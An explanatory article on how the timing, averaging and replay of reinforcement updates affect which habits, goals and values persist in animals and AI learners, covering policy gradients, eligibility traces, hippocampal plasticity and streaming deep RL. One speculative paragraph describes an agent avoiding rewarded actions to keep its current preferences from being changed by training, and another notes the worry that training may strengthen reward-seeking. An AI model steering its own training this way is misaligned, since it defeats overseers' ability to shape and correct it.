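# Online and Batched Reinforcement: How the Timing, Averaging and Replay of Updates Affect Which Dispositions Last

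## How reward changes a learner, and what online and batched learning are

Reinforcement learning is learning from reward. A person, an animal or a computer program acts, and the tendencies that led to the action grow stronger if the result is better than expected and weaker if it is worse. Psychologists have studied this process in animals since the nineteenth century. Computer scientists later built programs on the same principle, and reinforcement learning is now one stage in training the language models behind chatbots.

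Animals and artificial learners mostly learn on different schedules. An animal's brain changes while the animal is still acting, and during rest and sleep it reactivates some recent experiences. Most artificial learners collect many attempts, average their effects and then change once, often with the help of stored data. Anyone who reasons from one kind of learner to the other needs to know whether the schedule affects which habits and goals last, given the same rewards. Some AI safety researchers routinely reason this way, studying how people acquire their values to predict what training will do to machines.

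### Reward, credit and expectation

Suppose a woman moves to a new town. At one corner on her way to work, she can turn left past a bakery or go straight on. Her *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. On a hungry morning, for example, she is equally likely to turn left or go straight on at this corner. In an artificial learner, the policy is often a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The woman turns left, buys a bun and enjoys it. Her enjoyment is the *reward*, which for a program is a number.

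Leaving the house early, the left turn, the smell of bread and the song in her headphones all came before the bun. Working out which of them the reward should strengthen is called *credit assignment*, and brains and programs both do it imperfectly. If the song gets some of the credit, she will be a little more inclined to go to the bakery the next time she hears it.

After a few weeks she expects a certain amount from a visit, say 6 on a scale of 10. That number is a *value estimate*. A bun worth 8 then produces a *reward-prediction error* of +2, and a bun worth 4 an error of −2. The error need not wait for the bun. If she sees from across the street that the shutters are down, her expectation drops from 6 to perhaps 1, and she has an error of −5 on the spot. In symbols,

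δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward at this step, V(s) the value estimate for the situation she is leaving and V(s′) the estimate for the one she has entered. (Most programs also shrink V(s′) slightly, because it concerns the future.) A learner that computes δ at every step can also change at every step.

### The policy-gradient update

The plainest account of how reward changes a policy is the *policy-gradient* update, the basis of most reinforcement learning on language models. Write πθ(a | s) for the probability that a policy with parameters θ gives to action a in situation s. After one action and its reward R, the update is

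θ ← θ + α (R − b) ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

The last term is the direction to move the parameters to make the action just taken more probable. The *baseline* b is a reference level, often a value estimate, and R − b is the *advantage*. A positive advantage moves the policy towards the action and a negative one moves it away, with a larger movement when the advantage is further from zero. The step size α scales the whole update.

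Suppose a single parameter sets the probability that the woman turns left at the corner, which starts at 50%, and α is 0.5. If she turns left and gets a bun worth 8, against a baseline of 6, the probability of a left turn rises to 62%. If the bun is worth 4, the probability falls to 38%. Without the baseline, the bun worth 4 would raise it to 73%, because any positive reward makes the action she took more likely.

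The update follows from asking how the expected reward J depends on θ. Call one run from start to finish an *episode*, here a morning's walk, and write it τ. Expected reward is the sum, over all possible episodes, of each episode's probability times its reward. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the town's share in what happens does not depend on θ, so

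∇θ J = E( R(τ) Σt ∇θ log πθ(at | st) )

where E is the average over the episodes that the current policy would produce. Subtracting a baseline leaves this average as it was, provided the baseline does not depend on the action taken, because the probabilities of all actions sum to one and the gradient terms alone therefore average to zero. A good baseline only makes the estimates scatter less.

No learner can run through every possible episode. It has to estimate the average from N episodes that it has actually had:

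g = (1/N) Σi (R(τi) − b) Σt ∇θ log πθ(at,i | st,i)

If N = 1 and the policy changes immediately, this is *online learning*, so today's bun changes the policy that tomorrow's walk follows. If N = 1,000 and all 1,000 are collected before the policy changes, it is *batched learning*.

### What the updates leave behind

The reward R is a multiplier in the update and has no further role. The mathematics doesn't require the learner to think about reward or care about it. Updates build up *dispositions*, which are tendencies to act in certain ways in certain situations, and quite different dispositions can earn the same reward.

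Two women have turned left at the same corner on the same mornings to reach a bakery, and have eaten the same buns. One of them still turns left on a day when she is full and does not want a bun. She has a *habit*, an action that a situation triggers and that persists when its outcome is no longer wanted. The other changes her route when the bakery moves two streets away. She has a *goal*, a disposition to bring about an outcome, so she changes her action when it stops producing that outcome. If she still seeks out good bread after a year in a city where most of it is bad, in shops that look nothing like the first one, her liking for it is a *stable value*, a goal or preference that survives further learning and carries over to new situations. An observer cannot tell the two women apart until their appetite, the bakery's location or the city changes, and their rewards have been identical.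 Something else about the learner or the learning must therefore determine which disposition forms, and the schedule of updates is one candidate.

### Shard theory

de Font Reaulx, in a talk on what reward might correspond to in people, describes two demands on the idea that are hard to meet together. Reward should supply update signals, and so be simple enough to match signals that people are born with. It should also be what an agent is basically trying to achieve. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, keeps the update signal and gives up the claim that reward is what the learner aims at.

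*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes the theory that human values are influences on decisions, formed by reinforcement events and activated by particular situations. For example, when a friend smiles, the smile activates a person's reward circuitry. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke. The result is a "shard", an influence that becomes active in similar situations later.

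In an interview on an AI alignment podcast (Filan, 2023), Pope called reward the chisel that shapes values. He assumes that genes build very little specific behaviour into the parts of the brain that make decisions. Those parts learn to predict sensory input, while simple innate circuits reinforce whatever computation came just before a reward. Things that predict reward also become reinforcers. For example, if a dog's trainer always makes a sound before giving a treat, the sound eventually works as a reward by itself.

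Pope's picture makes sense of some behaviour that would be odd in someone who maximised a single consistent quantity, such as hiding biscuits from oneself. Pope argues that someone with fixed weights for biscuits and fitness would gain nothing by this, but that it is sensible if seeing a biscuit activates one influence and quiet reflection activates another. Other accounts of divided motivation also explain the behaviour, so it is weak evidence for shards in particular. Shard theorists also use "value" very broadly, so that it covers even a narrow reluctance to take a medical test that once brought bad news. In the terms above, that reluctance is a disposition, and it may well be neither a goal nor stable.

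*Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, says the programme aims to explain the systematic relationships between reinforcement schedules and learned values. If single reinforcement events build values, it should matter whether a learner registers each event as it comes, like a brain, or first averages a thousand of them, like a program. Pope told Filan that people's reward circuitry supervises their thinking continuously, all their lives. Yet he expects brains and artificial networks to reach similar results, for reasons that bear on the schedule.

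One of them is noise. Programmers usually train a network on small random samples of the data, called minibatches, and the randomness pushes it towards settings where small changes in the weights barely alter its behaviour. Neurons are noisy as well, so Pope expects a similar push in brains. When Filan asked how anyone tells noise in a brain from a signal that nobody understands yet, Pope said he had always heard the brain was noisy but did not know the observations behind the claim. Sampling noise also shrinks as the batch grows, whereas the noise in a neuron does not depend on batch size, so the resemblance depends on how large the batches are, which is one of the things in dispute.

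Pope also argues that the data shape a learner's biases more than its architecture does. He describes a small network that learned to tell whether points lay inside a circle. Correcting the trained network on a point near the edge mostly changed the radius of its circle instead of making an exception for that point. He takes this as a sign that brains and networks will converge where their experience is similar. But the same result is also a reason to expect the order of training to matter, because the effect of the correction depended on what the network had already learned.

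His most direct evidence for robustness is that blind people hold much the same moral values as sighted people, despite very different sensory experience. This is reasonable evidence against the view that values depend on small details of the input. It doesn't test whether they depend on the update schedule, because blind and sighted brains presumably update in the same way.

### What reinforcement leaves out

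Brains do much more than reinforcement. Pope gives the example of an experiment in which researchers sprayed extremely salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected the rats with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation. The rats immediately went to the sprayer and tried to get salt water out of it, even though all their experiences with it had been unpleasant. Pope, following the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, thinks that rats have an innate predictor of salt in the mouth. In this account, the predictor becomes linked over a lifetime to whatever the rat has learned to associate with salt, and an innate routine makes those things attractive when the body is short of salt.

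Filan objected that this does not look like a reward strengthening whatever came before it. Pope thought the difference was small because the brain is still selecting among behaviours, only by another criterion. Filan's point seems to matter more for the question of schedules, because the rats' preference reversed without any new reward. Timing and batch size therefore cannot explain the reversal, though they might affect how well the rats had learned where the salt was.

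Heredity raises a similar problem, since twins who grow up apart still share many preferences. Pope's starting guess is that almost any trait is half genetic and half environmental, and he thinks genes work mainly by setting what a person finds rewarding. This explains a sweet tooth well enough. But for Filan's test case, how often people pray, Pope could offer only indirect explanations, such as some people finding awe more rewarding.

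Top-down influences are even harder for shard theory to explain. In the theory, reward strengthens whatever was active just before it, for use in similar situations. But people also direct their attention and behavior using plans and beliefs that connect situations they have never experienced together. If the woman reads that the bakery cheats its staff, she may stop going without having eaten a single bad bun, and avoid the owner's other shops too. People probably acquired much of the content of their long-term plans through talk and imitation. Filan used himself as an example, a vegan who passes over the meat on a menu because of an argument and not because of the taste. Pope thought him unusual, and suggested that a learned preference for symmetry among beliefs was part of the explanation. That preserves the theory but weakens it, because if a learned principle can affect every meal at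 once, the beliefs a person already holds may matter more than any one reinforcement event.

Critics also doubt the claim about reward itself. As training covers a wider range of tasks, fewer things correlate with reward in all of them, so updates may most consistently strengthen a disposition to pursue reward directly. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a later assessment, finds the theory incomplete in important ways but not wrong, and judges that its applications so far have probably caused more mistakes than progress. It also raises the worry that a more goal-directed shard would eventually take control from the others. The loose collection of influences that reinforcement builds would then be temporary and would develop into something more unified.

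### Four differences between learning schedules

The contrast between brains that learn online and machines that learn in batches is too coarse to test. Pope, for example, welcomed a way of training language models that provides signals about good and bad text throughout the first, longest stage of training, not only at the end. He thought it was closer to the brain, whose reward circuitry is active from birth. It is closer in that respect, but each update still averages over a batch of text, much of it written by people, and in those respects the method is no more like a brain than earlier methods.

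Learning setups can differ in four separate ways. An update can come during an episode, right after it, or much later. It can use one episode or the average of thousands. The learner can use each experience once and discard it, or store experiences and replay some more than others. The experience can come from the learner's current behaviour (*on-policy* learning), or from the behaviour of an older version or someone else (*off-policy* learning).

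Timing, averaging and replay can vary largely independently. A learner could wait until night and then update on the day's episodes one by one, which delays the updates but doesn't average them. DQN, the deep Q-network that DeepMind built to play Atari games, updates every few steps while it plays, but each update averages over a few dozen steps drawn at random from a *replay buffer*, a store of its past experiences. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, gathers a batch under a fixed policy, makes several passes over it and then discards it, while a streaming agent stores no experiences.

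| Learner | When it updates | What one update averages | What it reuses | Whose behaviour it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | While acting, and again in rest and sleep | Often something close to a single episode | Selected experiences, through hippocampal replay | Mostly its own, recent and older; sometimes that of others |
| Streaming agent | At every step | One step | Nothing | Its own, current |
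| DQN | Every few steps | A few dozen stored steps | Stored steps, many times over | Mostly its own older policies |
| PPO | After each batch | Hundreds or thousands of steps | The latest batch, for a few passes | Its own, current or very slightly old |
| Language model in reinforcement learning | After each batch of answers | Typically hundreds of answers or more | Usually little | Its own recent answers, after earlier training on human text |

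The entries for the animal are the least certain, since nobody can measure a batch size in a brain. Even so, they are enough to show that the contrast between animals that learn online and machines that learn in batches is too simple. Hippocampal replay, the reactivation during rest or sleep of neural activity from earlier or possible experiences, gives brains a form of offline learning, and streaming agents are machines that learn online.

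Timing could also matter if a learner can foresee its own updates. Suppose an agent likes raspberries and expects a large reward for eating blueberries. If each reward immediately strengthens the particular thoughts that preceded it, eating blueberries will make the agent like them. An agent that wants to keep liking raspberries should then avoid blueberries, much as people refuse a first dose of an addictive drug. If training instead keeps or discards whole policies according to their total reward per episode, the agent has a reason to eat the blueberries, because a high total preserves the entire policy, including the liking for raspberries. The argument is speculative, and it depends on credit assignment as much as on timing, because a policy-gradient method can wait until the end of an episode to update and still change some dispositions more than others.

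In one idealised case, the schedule of updates should make no difference to the final result. Suppose a learner keeps a separate table entry for each action in each situation, continues to try every action everywhere, and trains without limit, with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. Under standard methods, it will reach the same value estimates whichever schedule it uses. Real learners use the same weights or synapses for many situations, stop trying actions they have come to avoid, and train for only a limited time, so the order and grouping of their updates can affect what they end up learning.

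## Learning from one experience at a time

Several minutes may pass between the woman's left turn and her first bite of the bun. A learner that stores its walks can look up what she did at the corner, but one that changes after each experience and then discards it needs some mark of recent actions that lasts until the reward comes. Researchers call this mark an *eligibility trace*. They build it into programs and have looked for it in the connections between neurons.

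### One update, step by step

A program keeps one trace for each of its parameters. At every step all the traces shrink by the same proportion, and the parameters behind the latest action gain an addition:

zₜ = γλ zₜ₋₁ + gₜ

Here zₜ is the list of traces at step t, and gₜ is the gradient, which measures how strongly each parameter affected the learner's latest action or value estimate. The discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less, and λ sets how far back credit reaches. Both lie between 0 and 1. When the learner has computed its reward-prediction error δₜ, it changes all its parameters at once:

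θ ← θ + α δₜ zₜ

Suppose the woman starts a song, turns left and opens the bakery door, and a separate parameter controls each action. Let γ be 1, λ 0.5 and the step size α 0.1. When she starts the song, its trace is 1. When she turns left, the song's trace falls to 0.5 and the turn's trace is 1. When she opens the door, the traces for song, turn and door are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. She has expected a bun worth 6 all along, so every error so far has been zero and the parameters haven't changed. The bun turns out to be worth 8, so the error is +2 and the parameters rise by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. A bun worth 4 would have lowered them by the same amounts.

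The song had nothing to do with the bun, yet it gets a quarter as much credit as opening the door, because a trace measures how recently something happened, not whether it caused the reward. Averaging over many walks would cancel most of the song's credit, but by the next morning an online learner is already a little more inclined to play the song.

It is tempting to think that updating at every step must itself assign credit differently from waiting until the end of the walk. With traces it mostly doesn't. If the learner kept its parameters fixed during the walk and only added up the changes, the total (leaving out α) would be

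Σₜ δₜ zₜ = Σₜ gₜ (δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …)

A learner who waited until the evening would compute the right-hand side by taking each action in turn and adding up the errors that followed it. The two schedules differ only because the online learner's later actions and expectations already reflect earlier updates. For example, the error from the closed shutters weakens the left turn immediately, so she may behave differently at the next corner. Over a short walk with a small α, the difference is slight. It can grow large for an animal or a robot whose experience has no natural end, because each update affects what the learner does next and so what it learns from.

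### Traces in the brain

Neurons fire within milliseconds, while reaching for something or walking into a room takes seconds. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, reviewed experiments on how a synapse, the connection between two neurons, might bridge that gap. The theory that they describe has two stages:

de/dt = η f(x) g(y) − e/τ

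dw/dt = e M(t)

In the first equation, x is the activity of the sending neuron and y is the state of the receiving one. When both are active together, they raise a hidden trace e at the synapse, at a rate η, and the trace then fades with time constant τ. The strength of the synapse, w, changes only if a third signal, M, arrives while the trace is still there. A negative M weakens the synapse. M could be a burst of dopamine, a chemical that many neurons release when a reward is better than expected. Dopamine spreads widely, but it changes only the synapses that have a trace.

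Theorists had proposed such rules decades earlier, but direct evidence of traces lasting seconds came only in the 2010s. In *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity*, Yagishita, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2014) studied neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions. They used light to stimulate the dopamine inputs separately from the inputs that carry ordinary signals. Spines, the small bumps where a neuron receives input, grew only when dopamine came between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the ordinary input. An enzyme in the neuron's thin outer branches was active only within that window. In *A silent eligibility trace enables dopamine-dependent synaptic plasticity for reinforcement learning*, Shindou, Shindou and colleagues studied such traces with electrical recordings from the mouse striatum. Activity there leaves a trace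 that has no visible effect until dopamine turns it into a stronger synapse.

The window in these neurons doesn't exactly match the program's formula. In the formula, the latest action always has the largest trace, but dopamine that arrived within the first 0.3 seconds didn't make the spines grow. Spine growth is also far from being a habit, and nobody has traced the growth of one such spine through to a change in an animal's behavior.

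Two seconds is too short to connect a bun with a corner several minutes away. The usual answer is that dopamine follows the reward-prediction error, which can occur before the woman gets the bun. After a few visits, the sight of the bakery's sign produces a positive error, which can strengthen whatever she did in the previous two seconds. Then something that comes before the sign begins to predict it, and so on back to the corner. If this is right, credit travels backwards along a chain of cues, and a habit depends on which cues along the way happened to be reliable.

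The hippocampus, a region important for memory, can change even faster. Some of its neurons, called place cells, fire when an animal is in one particular spot, the cell's place field. A place field can form after a single *plateau potential*, a long-lasting electrical signal in the neuron's branches. According to *Rapid memory encoding in a recurrent network model*, experimenters can also trigger a plateau by injecting current into the cell. The cell then becomes tuned to a place, apparently because synapses that were active within several seconds of the plateau have changed. The key study is by Bittner and colleagues in 2017, and *A realistic computational model for the formation of a Place Cell* calls its evidence for this time window convincing. In a later experiment on running mice, *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations*, silent neurons acquired their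 fields in a single lap, after 23 laps on average. They had been active at that spot in only about one of those earlier laps, so the fields had not built up gradually.

*Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* (Cone and Shouval, 2021) models this process with traces that last for seconds and an instructive signal that converts them into stronger or weaker synapses. The process only partly resembles reinforcement, because the instructive signal is the plateau, which need not have anything to do with reward, and synapses active shortly after it can change too. A second plateau can also undo part of the first one's effect. In *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations*, plateaus strengthened weak inputs and weakened strong ones, so a new plateau could reshape an existing field. Place fields therefore show that one experience can change a neuron's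 behaviour on the next lap, but whether the change lasts depends on consolidation.

### Pigeons and accidental reward

In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner reported an experiment in which pigeons seemed to mistake a coincidence for cause and effect. He put hungry pigeons in a cage where a feeder swung into reach for a few seconds at regular intervals, whatever the birds were doing. Six of the eight birds developed a clear routine. One turned anticlockwise around the cage between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

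Skinner's explanation follows from the trace. A bird happens to be turning when the food arrives, so it turns more often. It is then more likely to be turning when the next food arrives, which strengthens turning again. Nothing in the cage rewards turning over any other action, and the routine comes entirely from the bird's own early behaviour. Skinner called the result superstition. One bird repeated its hopping step more than 10,000 times after the food had stopped.

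In 1971 John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment and recorded what the birds did second by second between feedings. Their records fit Skinner's account badly. Early in each interval, birds turned, paced or moved along the walls, but they had usually stopped by the time food came. Late in the interval, almost all the birds pecked at the wall near the feeder. Accidental reward should have led different birds to different final actions, and it cannot easily explain the earlier activities, which rarely came just before food.

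The way pecking took over was even harder to reconcile with Skinner's account. In the first sessions the birds mostly had their heads in the feeder opening when food arrived, so coincidence should have strengthened that action, but pecking replaced it. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that food at regular intervals brings out behaviours pigeons already have for times when food is near or far off, and that reward then selects among them.

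The classic example of accidental credit is probably not one, or at least not mainly one. Accidental credit is still a mathematical property of any learner that uses traces, so the song in the example above still gets its 0.05. But the pigeon results are a reason not to predict an animal's behavior from the formula alone, because what the animal already tends to do in a situation can outweigh the coincidences that an update rule would reward.

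### Which rule people follow

Whether people learn by anything like these updates is a separate question from whether their synapses have traces. Haith (2026), in *Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning as a General Theory of Practice-Based Motor Skill Learning*, applied the policy-gradient update with a batch size of one to the practice of physical skills. His simulated learner draws each movement a from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². After each attempt it moves the mean:

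μ ← μ + α (r − r̄) (a − μ)/σ²

The baseline r̄ is a running average of recent rewards. If a throw is faster than usual and gets closer to the target than recent throws did, the average throw becomes a little faster. A similar rule adjusts the variance, so the learner can also become more consistent.

Haith compared simulations with published data from three tasks. In a virtual game of skittles, both people and the model first improved their average throw and then slowly reduced their scatter. In the second task, people steered a cursor with both hands through a confusing mapping. A model that started at random needed about 1,000 attempts to reach people's starting level. When Haith started it from each person's early performance instead, its improvement over the next 2,000 or so attempts closely followed theirs. In the third, people guided a cursor through a narrow arc, and both they and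 the model improved steadily over about 1,000 attempts.

This is a good fit from a very simple rule, but it is weak evidence about the schedule. Haith chose the learning rates to match the speed of human learning, and he assumed a batch size of one without comparing it with larger batches. A learner that averaged ten attempts before each change might well produce similar curves. One reviewer pointed out that in all three tasks people could see how far and in which direction they had missed, and could have corrected the error directly. Haith also had to limit the size of each update, because single attempts sometimes produced changes large enough to make learning unstable.

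In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues tested the rule itself more severely. They had 862 people make more than 600,000 choices in total among four options whose payoffs drifted over time. In the standard model, a person keeps one value estimate per option and moves it a fraction of the way towards each new reward. The researchers replaced parts of this model with small neural networks, one part at a time, and measured how well each version predicted the choices of people left out of its training data, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

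| Model | What can affect the next choice | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard model | One value per option, and a tendency to repeat or switch | 60.6% |
| Same structure, any update formula | The same | 60.8% |
| With context | Also the values of the other options | 65.4% |
| With separate memory | A rich memory of past rewards and of past choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted network | Anything in the history | 68.3% |

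The second row is the most informative. When Eckstein and colleagues let the network learn any formula for updating the values, it learned almost the standard one and predicted choices no better. The model's weakness was that it stored only one number per option, which cannot capture how people's choices depended on recent rewards, on how rich the whole session had been and on their own earlier patterns of choice. For example, people were more likely to stay with an option whose reward had just gone up, as if they expected the rise to continue. A running average produces the opposite preference because, for the same latest reward, it is higher when the earlier reward was higher.

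The model with separate memory doesn't use reward-prediction errors to update its values. It converts each reward directly into a value, and the memory determines how much value a given reward produces. The memory changes after every choice, so the result is compatible with online learning, but it counts against the idea that each reward simply adds a small amount to a lasting tendency. Part of the richer models' advantage may come from capturing differences between people as well as learning within each person, which the researchers could not fully rule out. The task also lasted only 150 choices per session, and what people keep in mind for ten minutes may have little to do with the dispositions they keep for years.

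### Streaming deep reinforcement learning

Programs offer a cleaner test because their designers can remove storage and averaging. Early reinforcement learning algorithms were designed for streaming, and they worked when each parameter affected only a few situations. Streaming worked poorly with deep neural networks, which have many layers of shared parameters. DQN's designers reported that learning could get stuck or diverge without the replay buffer.

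Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, named this failure the *stream barrier* and measured it. They limited DQN, PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic, a method for controlling robots that relies on a large replay buffer) to storing one step of experience at a time and updated immediately after each step. They tested DQN on 58 Atari games and the other two on 50 simulated control tasks. Even with the best of 30 settings chosen separately for each task, typical performance was close to a random policy's. Two older algorithms designed for streaming also failed when used with deep networks. Performance generally recovered, though not always smoothly, as the researchers increased the amount of stored experience again.

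This experiment shows that ordinary deep learners depend on their buffers, but it doesn't isolate the reason. Reducing the buffer to one step removes the averaging, the mixing of old and new experience, and the chance to reuse a step, all at once. The fixes that worked are better evidence of the cause. Elsayed and colleagues' recipe, Stream-X, makes three kinds of change to a basic learner with eligibility traces.

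First, Stream-X puts its inputs and rewards on a common scale, because in a streaming learner each value has its full effect on an update instead of being mixed with others in a batch. It keeps running estimates of the average and spread of its inputs and of the spread of its rewards, and uses them to rescale every new value.

Stream-X's second change is to the network. Successive steps of a game are similar, and a long run of similar updates can distort the network's internal signals, so Stream-X rescales those signals in each layer. It also starts with most connections set to zero, which makes an update for one kind of situation interfere less with how the network handles others.

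Finally, Stream-X limits how far any parameter can move in one step. For each parameter it tracks a slowly decaying maximum v of recent proposed changes u, and divides by it:

vₜ = max(β vₜ₋₁, |uₜ|)

θ ← θ + α uₜ/(vₜ + ε)

Here β is slightly below 1 and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. No update can move a parameter by more than α. Suppose the proposed changes to a parameter are usually around 0.1 and one surprising step produces a change of 10. A plain learner would move the parameter a hundred times as far as usual. Stream-X moves it by about α, which is roughly the size of an ordinary large update. It then shrinks ordinary changes to around a hundredth of α until the maximum has decayed.

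A Stream-X agent learns from one experience at a time, but the method works partly because it prevents any single step from having a large effect. That limit matters for comparisons with animals, because a mouse's place cell can acquire a field in one lap. The agent's running averages and maxima also preserve a compressed history, so it doesn't judge each experience entirely by itself.

With one fixed setting per algorithm, Stream-X did much better than the other streaming methods and often matched the batched ones. It outperformed PPO and SAC when the environment kept changing. In one simulation, a four-legged robot walked on a floor whose friction alternated between levels. The streaming agent recovered repeatedly, and the batched learners, which were still learning from experience of the previous floor, could not match it. Another version of Stream-X learned the game Pong from the screen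 image on a microcontroller, a tiny computer with very little memory.

Streaming still wastes experience, since the learner uses each step once. Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026), in *Squeezing More from the Stream*, tried to get more from each step by also training the network to predict its own internal state up to five steps ahead. Simply adding this task made learning unstable, again because neighbouring steps are so similar. They fixed this by removing the part of each new prediction update that pointed in the same direction as recent ones. The resulting agents learned faster and scored higher than earlier streaming agents on three sets of games. But these agents kept a few recent steps and a slowly changing copy of the network, so they were not strictly streaming agents.

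Another way to reduce interference is to give different situations different parameters. Rawlinson and Kowadlo (2026), in *Active perception and disentangled representations allow continual, episodic zero and few-shot learning*, built a small agent that plays a mouse in a garden and decides whether to approach, eat or flee from what it meets. A frozen language model describes each object, and a sparse memory learns what to do, with each experience changing only a few parameters. The agent needed about as much experience when it updated at every step without replay as when it used small batches. This is only one toy world, but the result fits the idealised case of a learner with a separate table entry for each situation, where the update schedule should matter little.

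Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, combined the two schedules. They used batched PPO to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a target, then switched to streaming and abruptly disabled a leg, made the floor slippery or moved the region where targets appeared. The best streaming versions raised the success rate by up to 90% over the original policy, and the best success rates of the top four exceeded those of batched on-policy learning by 60% on average. Streaming helped less on tasks where a robot handles objects, and performance on them sometimes declined as training went on.

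All of these papers measure performance, such as game scores and success rates, but don't establish which goals the agents acquired. The robot with the shifted targets comes closest to showing this, because a policy that had learned to walk to the target wherever it was should have coped better than one that had learned to walk straight ahead. But the researchers measured how well success returned with further training, and either policy could have recovered that way. Vitchutripop and colleagues also deliberately left out whether the robot could still do what it had learned before the change. An agent may adapt quickly to a slippery floor by overwriting its old way of walking. If so, the speed that makes streaming attractive would also make the agent's dispositions short-lived.

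## What averaging over many episodes keeps and what it cancels

Averaging over many walks would cancel most of the credit that the song in the woman's headphones gets for the bun. It would leave the credit for the smell of fresh bread almost intact, even though the smell doesn't make the bun any better, because the smell is strong on nearly every morning when the buns are good and faint when they are stale.

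### Three arrows and one reward

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right after seeing three arrows, A, B and C. An arrow counts as +1 if it points right and −1 if it points left. The agent earns a reward of 1 for going the way A points and 0 otherwise. Arrow C agrees with A in 95% of episodes, and B points at random. The policy has one weight for each arrow:

P(right) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m = wA·A + wB·B + wC·C

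All the weights start at zero, so the agent is equally likely to choose either action at first. With a baseline of 0.5, a correct choice has an advantage of +0.5 and a wrong one −0.5. The policy gradient on A's weight is therefore 0.25 after every episode. The gradient on B's or C's weight is 0.25 if that arrow pointed the same way as A and −0.25 if it didn't. These gradients don't depend on which action the agent chose, because moving away from the wrong action is the same as moving towards the right one.

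| Arrow | Agrees with A | Gradient from one episode | Average over 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | Half the time | 0.25 or −0.25 | 0, give or take 0.025 |
| C | 95% of the time | 0.25, occasionally −0.25 | About 0.225, give or take 0.011 |

After one episode, all three weights are equally large, and an agent that changed at this point would rely on B as much as on A. After 100 episodes, B's average is close to zero. After 10,000, it would typically be within 0.0025 of zero, but C's would still be about 0.225. Averaging removes coincidences and keeps whatever consistently accompanies reward, including things that don't cause it. A and C can be separated only by the episodes where they disagree, which are one in twenty.

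### When small steps add up to the same thing

Now suppose a batched agent takes one step of size 1 along the 100-episode average, while an online agent takes a step of size 0.01 after each of the same 100 episodes. The online agent's weights end at about 0.246 on A and 0.221 on C, compared with 0.25 and 0.225 for the batched agent. B's weight is again close to zero. The online agent's weights on A and C are slightly smaller because its choices improve slightly over the episodes, and the gradient shrinks as choices become more reliable. An online learner with small steps therefore also averages over episodes, with the running total stored in its weights.

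The two agents behave differently when both take large steps, say of size 8. If all the arrows agree in the first episode, the online agent's weights are now 2, 2 and 2. When B later points the wrong way and C the right way, the agent makes a mistake 12% of the time, compared with 0.2% when B also points the right way. The batched agent ends its first 100 episodes with weights of 2 on A, about 1.8 on C and typically between -0.2 and 0.2 on B, so B hardly affects its choices. The online agent will mostly unlearn B, since B points the wrong way in half of all later episodes, but until then its choices are affected by B having been right by chance in the first episode.

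Batched and online learning can also give different results when the network is strongly nonlinear. A batched learner computes every gradient from the same starting weights, whereas an online learner computes each gradient from the weights left by the previous step. This makes little difference in the arrow example, because the curve there is nearly straight around zero. But in a deep network, the effect of the fiftieth experience may depend heavily on how the first forty-nine changed the weights.

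The arrows also appear whatever the agent does, which is rarely true outside examples like this one. If one bad bun makes the woman stop turning left, she gets no more evidence about the bakery. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, describe this kind of vicious cycle, in which a bad update produces a worse policy, which then leads to worse updates.

### Gradient noise

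The random part of an averaged gradient is called *gradient noise*. Its variance falls as 1/N when the learner averages N independent episodes, so its typical size falls as 1/√N, and halving it takes four times as many episodes. A useful yardstick is the *gradient noise scale*, the batch size at which the random and systematic parts of the gradient are equally large:

noise scale = (variance of one episode's gradient, summed over all parameters) / (squared length of the average gradient)

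In the arrow example the noise scale is about 0.66, less than a single episode, so the example has unusually little noise. In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) measured the noise scale while training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. Each update averaged up to about a thousand answers, but the batches were still 60 to 2,000 times smaller than the noise scale. By the formula, the random part of each update was roughly 8 to 45 times as long as the systematic part.

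Such a model can still learn because the noise changes direction from one update to the next, while the systematic part doesn't. Most of the noise cancels across successive updates, much as it does in the online agent. A batched learner therefore still acts on some noise, and an online learner also averages out coincidences over time.

### Gradients that many examples share

Neural networks have enough parameters to memorise a dataset with random labels, yet on real data they usually learn patterns that hold for new examples. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed that the same arithmetic explains this. On this account, similar examples have similar gradients, which add up, while the gradients particular to single examples don't, so training changes the network mostly in ways that help many examples at once.

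Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, worked through a case with four training examples that share one feature and each have another of their own. Either kind of feature could fit the data. In the average gradient, the shared feature's component is four times as large as each individual feature's, so the network learns to rely mainly on the shared feature.

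There is reasonable evidence for the idea. When Chatterjee scrambled some of the labels in a set of handwritten digits, the network learned the correctly labelled digits faster than the scrambled ones. Chatterjee and Zielinski also measured how much the examples in a set of 50,000 photographs help one another. While the network was making most of its progress, a typical photograph's gradient helped with about 20 photographs, counting itself. Images of random noise helped one another much less. But the measure is crude. In another network it rose surprisingly high even for random images, and the difference from real ones was clear only in the early layers.

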